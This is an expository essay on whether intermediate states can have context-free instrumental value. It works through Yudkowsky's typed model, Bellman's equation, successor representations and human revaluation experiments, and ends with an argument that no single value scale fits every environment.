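# Instrumental and final utility: can intermediate states be given a value that does not depend on context?

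## Final outcomes and intermediate states

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions whose results are uncertain. It begins with a ranking of results, and in the textbook case nothing that matters happens after the result, but ordinary choices are seldom like that. People choose between holding money and holding shares, between knowing a fact and not knowing it, or, in chess, between being a rook ahead and having the safer king, and they want these things mostly for what comes later. The question is what kind of value these intermediate states have, and whether that value depends on context.

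*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives an everyday example of a chain of means. Someone wants chocolate, which the supermarket sells. He needs the car to get there and his keys to open the car door, so he puts the keys in his pocket. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the supermarket. The keys still open the car, but he no longer has a reason to carry them, get into the car or drive. He puts the keys down and orders a chocolate pizza instead.

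Every link lost its worth at once because each got its worth only from the next. The keys may still be good for tomorrow's drive to work, but they have lost the worth they had as a means to the chocolate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes the general pattern: if A is good because of B, B because of C, and so on down to Z, which is good for its own sake, then only Z adds to the value in the world. A shorter route to Z would lose nothing. So we can't add up the worth of the keys, the drive, the shop and the chocolate, because the sum would count the chocolate four times.

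A final outcome is a complete result, described in everything the agent cares about, after which nothing further counts. Its final utility is a number representing how much the agent wants it for its own sake. A lottery is a list of possible results with their probabilities, and its expected utility is the average of the results' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry in an online reference work, gives the example of an agent with utility 0 for no ice cream, 5 for vanilla and 8 for chocolate. The agent will take certain vanilla (5) over an even chance of chocolate or nothing (4), but it will take a 70 per cent chance of chocolate (5.6) over certain vanilla. Doubling all the utilities, or adding 5 to each, changes neither choice. Both changes also preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, so the gap from vanilla to chocolate is still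 60 per cent of the gap from nothing to vanilla.

An intermediate state is a situation on the way to a final outcome, from which more choices or events follow. Its instrumental value is the final utility that the agent can expect from it, given what can happen next and what the agent can still do. In symbols, with s for the state, o for the final outcomes and u for final utility:

V(s) = Σ P(o | s) · u(o)

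The probabilities in this formula already include the agent's own later choices, so one usually computes such values from the last stage back to the first. Suppose chocolate has utility 1 and an evening without it has utility 0. The man has a 0.9 chance of getting chocolate with the keys in his pocket and a 0.5 chance without them, when he depends on a delivery service, so the keys are worth 0.4 to him. After the broadcast, his chance is 0.5 with or without the keys, so they are worth nothing, although neither the keys nor his taste for chocolate has changed.

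### Yudkowsky's typed model

English uses the verb "want" for both final and instrumental goals. "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin" have the same form, though the speaker would drop the second wish on learning that penicillin was poison to her. Yudkowsky therefore describes the distinction in the style of a programming language that does not convert values of one type into another. His model has four elements: a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome, and a conditional probability function that gives the probability of each outcome for a given action.

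In his example, the sister has pneumonia. Her living has utility 1 and her dying has utility 0. If her brother gives her penicillin, she lives with probability 0.9, and if he does not, she lives with probability 0.3. The expected utility of giving it is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and that of withholding it is 0.3. Under the decision rule, he should choose the action with the larger expected utility, which is giving it. All four values are real numbers, but 1 and 0 are utilities of outcomes, while 0.9 and 0.3 are expected utilities of actions.

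The separation has some use in argument. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who holds that everyone is selfish, and that a mother helps her son only because believing he is well makes her happy. When told of a mother who dies pushing her son out of the way of a truck, the philosopher replies that she must have valued that decision more than the alternatives. His original claim was that the only outcomes with utility are states of one's own mind, but his reply is about the expected utility of an action. Every chooser in the model picks the action they rank highest, whatever they care about, so the fact that the mother did so cannot show that she cared about her own feelings.

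Yudkowsky notes that the model contains no instrumental values. It links actions directly to outcomes and leaves out the events in between. Throwing a rock leads to an apple on the ground, for example, but the model includes neither the rock's flight nor its impact on the branch. Including these intermediate events requires representing how events cause other events. Some state B may then tend to lead to a desired outcome C, regardless of how B was reached. If so, a planner can save a great deal of work by first finding a B that leads to C and then an action that leads to B, instead of tracing every action through to the end.

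On this account, instrumental value is a computational shortcut that the planner should drop wherever the regularity fails. Yudkowsky calls it a "leaky abstraction", a programmers' term for a simplification that sometimes exposes the details it hides. For example, someone going to the shop for chocolate has good reason to get inside the car, but would not tear off the door with a steam shovel to do so.

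"Instrumental value" can mean two things in this claim. One is the quantity V(s), which exists in any world to which one can assign probabilities, however irregular, and is not leaky. The other is a stored number that a planner worked out on one occasion and reuses on the next. This number is leaky, and it can go wrong in more than one way. In the steam shovel example, the description is too coarse because "inside the car" covers both an intact car and a wreck, and giving the two states separate numbers fixes the problem. A finer description doesn't help in the earthquake example, because no description of the keys, however detailed, reveals whether the shop still has chocolate. One could include the condition of the shop in the state, but the number would then apply to the keys and the shop together and would not give the value of the keys elsewhere.

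Instrumental value also depends on which probabilities go into the formula, because P(o | s) can stand for an agent's opinion or for the facts about its surroundings. Yudkowsky ties instrumental value to belief, since someone who came to think that penicillin causes pneumonia would see no use in it. The philosopher Rae Langton ties it to the facts, observing in *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007) that penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anyone discovered its powers. Both are right, each under a different reading of P(o | s). When an agent's opinion differs from the facts, the agent can be clear about its ends and still put the wrong value on every step towards them.

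### A rescue that destroys the Earth

We can value something for itself and still give it up because of its consequences. This is a problem for a natural way of distinguishing instrumental from final values, which says that we want some things only if they have certain consequences and others whatever their consequences. Yudkowsky proposes this test and then gives a case against it. If saving his sister with penicillin would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would weep and withhold the drug. His wish to save her therefore depends on consequences, so the test wrongly implies that he never valued her life for itself.

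The typed model avoids the conclusion by refusing to let outcomes lead to other outcomes. "She recovers and then the Earth is destroyed" is a single outcome with a single utility. To see what this does, give the sister's life a weight of 1 and the Earth's survival a weight of a million, and add them:

| Complete outcome | Final utility |
|---|---|
| She lives, the Earth survives | 1,000,001 |
| She dies, the Earth survives | 1,000,000 |
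| She lives, the Earth is destroyed | 1 |
| She dies, the Earth is destroyed | 0 |

If giving penicillin leads to the third line and withholding it leads to the second, he withholds it. But of any two lines in which the same thing happens to the Earth, the one in which she lives is better. To say that he values her life for itself is to say that it is a term in the utility of the whole outcome, even though other terms can outweigh it.

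If a black hole swallows the Earth, the sister dies too, so "she lives" in the third line of the table can only mean that she recovered from her pneumonia. That is surely worth less than her recovery in the first line, where she has fifty years ahead of her. Her brother wanted her to recover mostly for the sake of the life that would follow, and to that extent her recovery was a means. The original model, which assigned 1 to living and 0 to dying, had therefore put utilities on intermediate states. Those utilities were usable because the model assumed an ordinary future after each state. Most utilities that people write down in practice are very likely averages over futures they have not spelled out, and will no longer be right if those futures change.

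Complete outcomes therefore give a clear answer, but using them has two drawbacks. First, if an "action" has to stand for a whole sequence of acts, the number of actions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Ten successive choices between two acts already make 1,024 actions. Yudkowsky notes that a human planner would immediately discard every plan that begins with shooting himself in the foot, but the flat model cannot, because it treats each sequence as a single action and has no first step to reject. Second, if an outcome may include anything the agent might care about, someone can defend almost any odd pattern of choice by pointing to some difference between the outcomes, so the theory has content only if something limits which differences count.

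### Parts, sources and processes

Philosophers have several other contrasts that look like the one between instrumental and final, and some of them use the same words for it.

A part of an outcome differs from a means to it, though common usage blurs the distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) reports that philosophers often count as a means whatever helps to bring about an end, including playing one measure of a sonata, which is part of the performance. The distinction matters for the question of context because the penicillin is valuable for its effects, whereas the measure is valuable as part of the performance, and its contribution may depend on the other parts. G. E. Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on intrinsic value, W. D. Ross found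 support for this in the judgment that it is better for a good person to be happy and a bad one unhappy than the reverse, although each arrangement contains one good person, one bad person, one happy life and one unhappy one.

Philosophers disagree about what such cases prove. Moore held that a part has the same intrinsic value everywhere and only its contribution to wholes varies. Jonathan Dancy thinks the part's own value can vary with context, even from good to bad. Anyone who still wants to find the value of a whole by adding the values of its parts must choose which parts to count. Three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30 make a whole worth 60, but if each pair also counts as a part, the total is 180. Gilbert Harman and others have therefore looked for a set of basic parts and would add only their values. None of this depends on causes or probabilities. Where the parts of an outcome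 interact, a part has no fixed worth, even if the agent knows exactly what will happen and no matter what regularities the world has.

Another contrast concerns the source of a thing's value. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that people confuse the distinction between ends and means with the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. A thing is intrinsically good if it has its goodness in itself, and extrinsically good if its goodness comes from somewhere else. Her example of a beautifully enamelled frying pan is meant to show that a thing can be valued for its own sake even though its value depends on its place in human life. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, state the general thesis that some final values are not intrinsic. Langton adds a case that fits neither of Korsgaard's ways of valuing a thing, in which a husband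 treasures his wedding ring for its association with his marriage, rather than for its own sake or for its effects. Langton would reserve "instrumental" for value that comes from effects, and treat it as one kind of extrinsic value.

In decision theory, an outcome can have final utility whatever the source of its value. If the husband would refuse a perfect copy of the ring even if the difference would affect nothing later in his life, then the ring's history belongs in the description of his final outcomes. Instrumental value in the sense of V(s) covers more than the value of causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a medical test whose results show that the patient is well but do not make the patient well. The state "the test came back clear" still has a higher expected final utility than the state "the test came back positive", and V(s) reflects that difference whether or not the test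 caused it.

People also care about how outcomes come about. The economist Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that preferences may be sensitive to the process of choice, including who does the choosing. A guest may be glad if the host hands her the last slice of cake but unwilling to take it herself, though she eats the same slice either way. Sen distinguishes the culmination outcome, which covers only what people end up with, from the comprehensive outcome, which also includes the process. The guest's reluctance need not be instrumental, since she may dislike being the one who took the slice even if she expects no reproach. When an agent cares about process, final outcomes must therefore be comprehensive ones, and an intermediate state can matter both for what it leads to and because having passed through it is part of the result.

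### What the worth of a state can depend on

With these set aside, the dependence of an intermediate state on its context takes a handful of forms.

The value of an intermediate state depends most obviously on what can happen next, including what the agent itself will do. Professor Procrastinate, a character whom the entry on instrumental rationality takes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, is invited to review a book. He ought to review it, and to do so he must accept, but if he accepts he will very probably never write the review. Professor Dispatch has the same invitation and, if he accepts, very probably will write it. Suppose a finished review is worth 1, a broken promise −1 and a refusal 0, and the chance of finishing is 0.1 for Procrastinate and 0.9 for Dispatch. Having accepted is then worth −0.8 to Procrastinate and 0.8 to Dispatch, although they have accepted the same task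 and value the final outcomes identically.

The value of a thing also depends on what else the agent has. In Arbital's ice-cream example, one helping of vanilla has utility 5, two have 7, three have 7.5, and four have only 3 because of the stomach ache. So a helping adds 5, 2 or 0.5, or subtracts 4.5, depending on how many came before it. The agent is still consistent, because consistency concerns complete outcomes and does not require each extra helping to add the same utility. A means can also be unnecessary because of what is already in place. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a doctor is certain to give a drug that will relieve a patient's pain. A second drug would cancel the effect of the first, then combine with it to form a third drug that relieves the pain. The second drug would be one of the causes of the relief, but there is no reason to give it.

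The value of an intermediate state can also depend on other people's choices. At an auction, a hundred pounds wins the lot if the only rival will stop at ninety, but not if the rival will go to a hundred and ten. The value of knowledge depends on what is still uncertain. A note about which of two roads is closed may save a traveller a day if she reads it at the fork, but it is of no use if she already knows, or if she has passed the fork and cannot turn back.

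The last and more disputed consideration is what might have happened instead. Everyone accepts that this matters in one sense. An aspirin that prevents a headache is good only by comparison with the headache, and comparing two expected utilities accounts for that. Possibilities that are no longer open are harder to deal with. Suppose one person turns down a guaranteed prize for a gamble and loses, while another loses a free raffle. Both now have nothing, and their prospects are the same. If the first person minds having given up the prize, her final outcome differs from the other's, and its description should include that fact. Otherwise, her preferences will seem to depend on events that never happened.

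An environment is the set of rules and probabilities that determine which states follow which actions, including what other players do. A state's context is everything besides the state itself that its instrumental value depends on. A context-free scale would give each intermediate state one fixed number, and those numbers would rank the states correctly in every environment of some stated class. Such a scale always exists for a single environment if the states are described finely enough, because V(s) supplies the numbers. The man with the car keys has such numbers on the morning before the earthquake, but they may not rank the states correctly in the afternoon, in another town, or when a second customer is on the way to the same shelf. The question is therefore how wide the class of environments can be before no single set of numbers works for all of them, and what an agent's preferences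 among intermediate states can then reveal about its ends.

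## How an intermediate state gets its value

The probabilities in V(s) = Σ P(o | s) · u(o) depend on the agent's later choices, and what it should choose later depends on the values of the states that follow. Calculating values backward from the final outcomes avoids this circularity.

In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) worked out the method for problems in which someone makes decisions at several stages and wants the best final state. The method finds a policy, a rule that gives the right decision for whatever state they are in. Bellman thought that listing every complete plan and picking the one with the largest return demands far too much information, because nobody needs to know today what they will do at every later stage. To find a policy, he relied on what he named the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was and whatever state it led to, the remaining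 decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal from that state onwards. If they were not, one could replace them with better ones and improve the whole policy.

Backward induction applies the principle one stage at a time. When no decisions remain, nothing further counts, so the value of a state is its final utility. When one decision remains, take each action in turn, multiply the value of every possible next state by its probability, and add the products. The largest of these sums is the value of the state, and the action that yields it is the one to choose. The same step, applied to these new values, gives the values with two decisions remaining, and so on back to the present. With n for the number of decisions remaining, a for an action and s′ for a possible next state:

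V₀(s) = u(s)

Vₙ(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₙ₋₁(s′)

The second line is Bellman's equation. Solving it by backward induction takes far less computation than comparing every policy. With five states, two actions and ten stages, backward induction takes at most 500 multiplications. A policy for the same problem specifies an action for each of the five states at each of the ten stages, so there are 2⁵⁰ policies to compare, about a million billion.

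An uncertain branch can be replaced by a single number under two assumptions. The first is that the agent cares about nothing in the branch except its expected final utility. The second, the Markov assumption, is that the description of a state includes everything in the past that affects the future. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999), a survey of planning under uncertainty, points out that the Markov assumption is a property of the model rather than of the system it describes. If a bus driver refuses passengers who were rude to him last week, for example, "holding the fare" is an incomplete description of the state. Adding whether the passenger was rude last week fixes this, but it increases the number of states.

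### A traveller with a ticket or cash

Suppose a traveller wants to reach the coast, which has utility 1, while any other outcome has utility 0. She holds either a train ticket or enough cash for the bus. On a normal day, the ticket gets her there with probability 0.9 and the cash with probability 0.6, so the ticket has a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and the cash has a value of 0.6. During a rail strike, the ticket gets her there with probability only 0.1, so its value falls to 0.1, while the value of the cash stays at 0.6. The cash is now worth six times as much as the ticket, even though the ticket, the cash and her desire to reach the coast are unchanged.

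If she doesn't know whether there is a strike, and gives it probability q, the ticket is worth 0.9 − 0.8q. This equals the value of the cash when q = 0.375. Suppose q is 0.25 and, one stage earlier, she is at a counter where a clerk lets her choose between the two. The ticket is worth 0.7 and the cash 0.6, so she takes the ticket, and being at the counter is worth 0.7. If she hears the morning's news before choosing, she takes the ticket on a normal day and the cash in a strike, which gives 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.825. The news is therefore worth 0.125 to her at the counter, but nothing once she has the ticket and can't exchange it.

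Time can reverse the ranking without any strike. Let the ticket be good for one train only, while buses leave every hour and are often full. She gets a seat on each bus with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and pays only if she boards. With n buses still to come, backward induction gives

Vₙ(cash) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × Vₙ₋₁(cash), with V₀(cash) = 0,

so the cash is worth 0.6 with one bus to come, 0.84 with two and 0.936 with three. A traveller who arrives early enough for three buses should prefer the cash to the ticket on a perfectly ordinary day.

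A ticket's value also depends on what else she holds. A second ticket for the same train adds nothing. A second ticket for a later train, if the two trains fail independently, cuts her chance of being stranded to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The two tickets together are worth 0.99, so the second adds only 0.09 to the first ticket's 0.9. One holding can also make another more valuable. If the station is too far away to walk to, she must spend the cash on a taxi before she can use the ticket. If the bus stops at her door, she can still use the cash for the bus instead. The ticket alone is then worth 0, the cash alone is worth 0.6, and the two together are worth 0.9, so the ticket adds 0.3 if she already has the cash.

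Other people's holdings affect the value in the same way. Bellman describes "games of survival", in which two players stake money against each other until one is ruined. The value of holding x when the opponent holds y is the probability of ruining the opponent when both play optimally, so the equation takes a maximum over the player's moves and a minimum over the opponent's. In the simplest such game, the players toss a fair coin for a pound at a time, and the probability is x/(x + y). Fifty pounds are worth 0.5 against an opponent with fifty pounds and about 0.09 against an opponent with five hundred.

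### Rewards along the way

The traveller's utility arrives all at once at the end. In many problems it is more natural to credit it step by step, as reward. Write R(s) for the reward that the agent collects in state s. Bellman's equation then becomes

Vₙ(s) = R(s) + maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₙ₋₁(s′), with V₀(s) = R(s).

The earlier version is the special case in which every reward before the last is zero.

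Boutilier and colleagues illustrate this with an office robot. At every stage it receives a reward of 3 if no coffee request is outstanding and 1 if no mail is waiting. Delivering mail always works, while delivering coffee works with probability 0.3 and can be tried again. Suppose both jobs are outstanding and the robot is holding either the mail or the coffee. With one action remaining, holding the mail is worth 1 and holding the coffee is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. With two actions remaining, the robot with the mail delivers it and receives 1 twice, for a total of 2. The robot with the coffee has a 0.3 chance of receiving 3 twice. If it fails, it still has the coffee and one action left, which is worth 0.9, so holding the coffee is worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 2.43. A robot that starts with neither should therefore fetch the mail if it has two actions remaining and the coffee if it has three.

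When a process has no fixed end, total reward may grow without limit. The usual remedy is to multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. Boutilier and colleagues mention an economic justification, that a reward received early can be invested, and another, that γ can be the probability that the process survives each step. For a robot with a one in ten chance of breaking down at each step, γ would be 0.9. Under such a discount, the value of a state no longer depends on the stage, because no stage is nearer to the end than any other. The expected time left still affects the value, but through γ.

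In an example from Bellman, someone owns two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and a machine that earns nothing by itself but is their most important possession. Each use of the machine either extracts a share of the gold in the chosen mine or wrecks the machine for good. If the next day's work would bring 50 kg with probability 0.8 in Anaconda and 90 kg with probability 0.5 in Bonanza, then Bonanza has the higher immediate expectation, 45 kg against 40. But a working machine is valuable because it can be used again, and it is more likely to survive a day in Anaconda. A day in Anaconda followed by a day in Bonanza yields 40 + 0.8 × 45 = 76 kg on average, while the reverse order yields 45 + 0.5 × 40 = 65 kg.

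The optimal policy is to divide the expected gain from each mine by the chance of wrecking the machine there, which gives 200 for Anaconda and 90 for Bonanza, and work the mine with the larger number. The owner can compute each mine's number without looking at the other mine. This is very close to a context-free scale, but Bellman warns against expecting the same elsewhere, because Karlin and Shapiro had found a counterexample in a more complicated process.

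### The agent's own later choices

Bellman's equation assumes that the agent will choose well at every later stage. Sometimes one wants to know what a state is worth to an agent who follows a given policy π, good or bad. The maximum then drops out, because π has already settled the action:

V^π(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V^π(s′)

V*(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′)

Bellman notes that more than one policy may be optimal but that all optimal policies share the same value function, V*. No policy does better than V* in any state. A state's value under the policy an agent actually follows can be far below V*. For example, Professor Procrastinate accepts a review and then very probably does not write it. Having accepted is worth −0.8 to him under the policy he will actually follow and 1 under the best policy, assuming he would finish if he sat down to write. Only the first value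 is useful for predicting what will come of his accepting.

The difference can change how states rank as well as how much each is worth. In a rail strike, the traveller's cash has a V* of 0.6 and her ticket has a V* of 0.1. If she always spends spare cash in the station bar, the cash has a value of 0 under her actual policy, and she is better off with the ticket. A change in her habits reverses the order even though the trains, the buses and her wish to reach the coast stay the same.

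### Why values along a route do not add up

Adding the values of states on one path counts the same result more than once. Suppose a route consists of buying a ticket, boarding the train and changing at the junction, and leads with certainty to an outcome worth 1. Each of the three states has value 1, but the whole route is worth 1, not 3.

An agent that chose routes by adding up the values of their intermediate states would choose badly. If a second route passes through only one intermediate state and is also certain to succeed, the sum is 3 for the first route and 1 for the second, though they are equally good. If the longer route instead fails half the time at its last step, its three states are worth 0.5 each. Their sum of 1.5 is still higher than the shorter route's 1, so the agent would take the longer route and halve its chance of arriving. If it could circle through valued states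 before setting off, each loop would add to the sum, and it would never set off.

Discounted rewards can be added because each is credited once, and changes in value can be added for the same reason. On a normal day, the value for the traveller with a ticket is 0.9. If she arrives she gains 0.1, and if she is stranded she loses 0.9, so the average change is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The changes along a journey add up to the final utility minus the value at the start, however many steps it has, so a long route earns no bonus for its length.

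### Two ingredients of a value

For a fixed policy, Bellman's equation is linear, and one can solve it for all states together. Let r be the list of rewards, one for each state, and let P be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy. Then V = r + γPV, and moving the last term to the left gives

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. Call the inverse M. *Reward Bases* reaches the same result by writing out the future step by step:

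M = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + …

The entries of P² are the probabilities of being in each state two steps later, those of P³ three steps later, and so on. M(s, s′) is therefore the expected number of visits to s′ if the agent starts in s, with later visits discounted. The table M is the successor representation, an idea that *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* traces to Dayan. The value of s is the sum, over all states s′, of M(s, s′) times the reward in s′.

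The traveller's ticket has a short row in this table. Her journey is a single step, so no discount is needed. On a normal day, the expected number of visits is 0.9 to the coast and 0.1 to the stranded state if she starts with the ticket, and 0.6 and 0.4 if she starts with the cash. If a storm halves the reward of the coast from 1 to 0.5, she multiplies the old visits by the new reward and gets 0.45 for the ticket and 0.3 for the cash. If there is a strike, the rewards stay the same but the ticket's row is wrong, and changing r cannot correct it.

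M is also specific to one policy. If the agent has never gone to some place, its expected visits there are zero, so a large reward that later appears there adds nothing to the computed values. A single M cannot give V* for every set of rewards, because new rewards may make a different policy best.

Whether a piece of news changes r, P or both depends on how the agent divides the world into states. If the reward is attached to the state "at the shelf", the earthquake that destroyed the supermarket's chocolate changes r. If the reward is attached to "eating chocolate", the earthquake changes P, because the shelf no longer leads there. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues that in open-ended decisions the agent makes this division itself, and that the division partly determines which problem the agent is solving. Her example is Masha, who has left the religion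 she was raised in but still plans lunch by asking herself "meat or dairy?" Two agents with the same ends and the same information can thus store that information in different places, so the same event may be easy for one to correct for and hard for the other.

Many learning methods store neither ingredient. In Q-learning, which Aronowitz describes, the agent stores one number for each action in each state. After each step, it moves the number for the action it took a fraction of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted highest number for the next state. If the traveller has learned from many normal days that the ticket is worth 0.9, and corrects by a tenth of the error each time, its value falls below that of the cash only after four failed journeys in a row, when it reaches 0.59. Until then she keeps choosing the ticket despite the strike. Only someone who knew the new probabilities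 could use Bellman's equation to detect the error at once, as an inconsistency between stored values.

Suppose, then, that an agent meets a change only on the later part of a route, and must afterwards choose at the beginning. Whether it chooses correctly depends on what it has stored:

| The agent stores | New reward on a familiar path | New reward in a place it has avoided | New transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
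| One value per state | fails | fails | fails |
| Expected visits under its own policy, and rewards | adjusts | fails | fails |
| One-step transitions, and rewards | adjusts | adjusts | adjusts |

The last row is the most robust and the most laborious, since the agent has to work through the steps again whenever it decides.

### What people appear to store

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) ran the experiment that the table suggests in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, a later modelling paper, describes the task. Participants first saw two sequences of three stimuli, each sequence followed by a different reward. Suppose A1, A2, A3 led to a reward of 10, and B1, B2, B3 led to a reward of 1 (the amounts are illustrative). In the second phase, the sequences began at A2 or B2, so participants did not see A1 or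 B1 during that phase. In the reward condition, the experimenters swapped the two rewards. In the transition condition, they swapped the third stimuli, so that A2 led to B3 and B2 led to A3, and each third stimulus kept its old reward. Participants then said whether they preferred A1 or B1.

B1 is now the right choice in both conditions, because it leads to a reward of 10 and A1 leads to 1. Someone who had stored only a value for each start would get both conditions wrong, while someone who worked through the steps would get both right. Someone who had stored expected visits would know that A1 leads to A3. After the reward swap, they would combine this with the new reward and switch to B1. After the transition swap, they would stay with A1, because they would still expect it to lead to A3, which still has a reward of 10.

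In two behavioural studies, Momennejad and colleagues found the uneven pattern, with people adjusting more readily to new rewards than to new transitions. They concluded that people store partly computed values, in the form of predictions about future states, and described this as a subtler and more cognitive kind of habit. The pattern is hard to explain if people store only bare values, because they would then fail equally in both conditions. It is less decisive against step-by-step planning because, as Momennejad and colleagues pointed out, a planner who learned new rewards faster than new transitions would also do better in the reward condition. The middle column of the table suggests a test, since such a planner should cope with a new reward in a place it has avoided, and someone relying on expected visits under their own past policy should not.

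Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, ran a larger version with 520 drinkers, half of them at high risk. Participants looked for money in a virtual apartment or for drinks in a virtual bar. Each environment had ten states and four routes. After 24 learning trials, participants completed nine trials starting in the middle, where they encountered the change, and then five test trials from the original start. The analysis included only participants who came to favour the best route during learning.

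Participants again adapted better to new rewards than to new transitions. Across the whole sample, the odds of switching to the newly best route were about 25 times higher after a change of reward on a familiar path than after a change of transitions. The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment switched no more often after a change of transitions than they did by mistake in a control condition that called for no switch. Momennejad's participants had shown some ability to adjust to new transitions, so the failure was more complete this time.

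People adjusted to the new reward in an avoided place about as well as to a new reward on a familiar path, contrary to what the ordinary successor representation predicts. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. People had hardly ever taken the avoided route during learning, and those who took it more did not adjust better.

At least two explanations remain. One is a planner who is slow to learn transitions. The other is a table of expected visits under a random policy, which gives weight to every branch whether or not the person would choose it. Participants might have formed such a table in the first four trials, when the experimenters made them take each route once. Musial and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation, in which people keep expected visits only for a few important states and also rely partly on simple stored values. This version fitted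 the full sample's choices somewhat better than the corresponding planner (average scores of 125.8 and 130.9, where lower is better, with standard errors of about 2.3). People also answered about 50 milliseconds faster after a change of transitions than after a change of reward, which would be unexpected if they were working through the new steps. But the researchers devised this explanation after seeing the results, and they say that the data do not rule out the planner.

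The setting also affected how much better people coped with new rewards than with new transitions. In the bar, this advantage shrank for both high-risk and low-risk drinkers, from odds about 73 times higher to about 9 times higher. The two groups did not differ in the size of the advantage. Musial and colleagues interpret the smaller advantage in the bar as a shift towards simple stored values. If they are right, the same person may store different information in different surroundings, and so make different mistakes after a change.

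Many models of how people build such a table assume that they correct the prediction for each state from the stored prediction for the next, so new information reaches earlier states one at a time over repeated journeys. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, tested this with reaction times in a task where people learned which stimuli tend to follow which. A rule that relies heavily on eligibility traces, a fading record of the states just visited, explained the behaviour best. Under such a rule, one complete journey can correct the predictions for every state along the way. In the revaluation experiments, people meet the change halfway along the route and then choose at the start, without a complete journey in between.

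## Why no single scale fits every environment

The rail strike reversed the order of the traveller's ticket and her cash, though she wanted the same thing as before. Replacing V with another fixed number for each state would not solve this, because any fixed numbers would rank the ticket and the cash the same way on both days.

Let C be a class of environments, and let V_E(s) be the instrumental value of state s in environment E under the best policy. A context-free scale for C is a function W that gives each intermediate state one number and meets the following condition for every environment E in C and every two states s and s′:

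W(s) > W(s′) just when V_E(s) > V_E(s′)

This requires only that W rank states in the same order as V. The magnitudes may differ, and W may be arbitrarily hard to compute. The agent's final utilities stay fixed throughout.

Suppose that C contains an environment E₁ in which s leads to the best final outcome and s′ to the worst, and another, E₂, in which these outcomes are reversed. Then W(s) must be larger than W(s′) to fit E₁ and smaller to fit E₂. No W can satisfy both requirements, so C has no context-free scale.

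A single scale fails whenever two environments rank a pair of states in opposite orders, even if no outcome is extreme. The traveller's normal day and the day of the strike are two such environments, so a class of only two can be too wide for one scale. If every environment in C ranks the states the same way, V from any one of them is a context-free scale for all of them.

Weakening the requirement on W doesn't help much. Suppose ties are allowed, as long as W never ranks a worse state above a better one. If, for every pair of states, two environments in the class rank them in opposite orders, W can meet this requirement only by assigning all states the same number, which leaves an agent no basis for choosing between them.

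The argument has five premises:

1. The scale gives each state a single number, which stays the same throughout the class.
2. A scale is correct only if it matches the order of V in every environment separately.
3. The states s and s′ are the same states in E₁ as in E₂.
4. The class contains both E₁ and E₂.
5. The agent prefers some final outcomes to others.

Without the single number, the scale would no longer be context-free, and an agent with no preferences among outcomes has no basis for choosing. A defender of the scale can still challenge the other premises. They can deny that s is the same state in both environments and include the context in its description, require W to be right on average instead of in each environment, or exclude one of the two environments from the class.

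### Writing the context into the state

"Holding a ticket during a strike" and "holding a ticket on a normal day" can have different values without contradiction. In principle, context can always be included in the description of a state in this way. Boutilier and colleagues note that if only a limited stretch of the past affects the future, the model can always be converted into a larger one whose states record that stretch.

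The drawback of the larger model is its size. Their office robot has five possible locations, a laboratory with five degrees of tidiness, and four yes-or-no features, such as whether the robot has coffee. That makes 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states, and each further yes-or-no feature doubles the number. If twenty such features affect a ticket's value (a strike, a storm, a closed road, a second ticket), the single state "holding a ticket" becomes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states. A traveller who made one journey a day would need about 2,870 years to encounter each of them once.

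A feature's possible values are seldom equally likely. If each of the twenty features independently has its usual value 99 times in 100, the state in which everything is usual occurs on about 82 days in 100, so a number stored for that state is used often. But a state in which only one particular feature is unusual, such as a strike on an otherwise normal day, occurs about once in four months, and most combinations of unusual values never occur. The traveller therefore has the least experience of the days on which context makes a difference. If she knew the environment well enough, she could still compute the value of a state she has never met, but she would have to do the whole calculation afresh, and the stored scale would save her no work.

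Taken to its limit, this reply makes the entire environment part of the state. A correct scale then exists trivially, because we can set W(s, E) = V_E(s), but it no longer gives the ticket a value that is independent of the environment.

### Averaging over environments

Often the traveller can't see whether there is a strike, so she can't tell which of the enlarged states she is in. She can still average the values across environments, weighting each by its probability. With a strike probability of 0.25, the ticket is worth 0.7 and the cash 0.6, so as long as she knows nothing more, she does best to take the ticket.

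If she keeps following the same two numbers once she knows of the strike, she takes the ticket, which is now worth 0.1, over the cash, which is worth 0.6. The average was correct only for an environment in which chance decides, after she has chosen, whether there is a strike. In a town where strikes are more common, the average would be different and may rank the cash first, so the values still depend on context through the weights used to calculate them.

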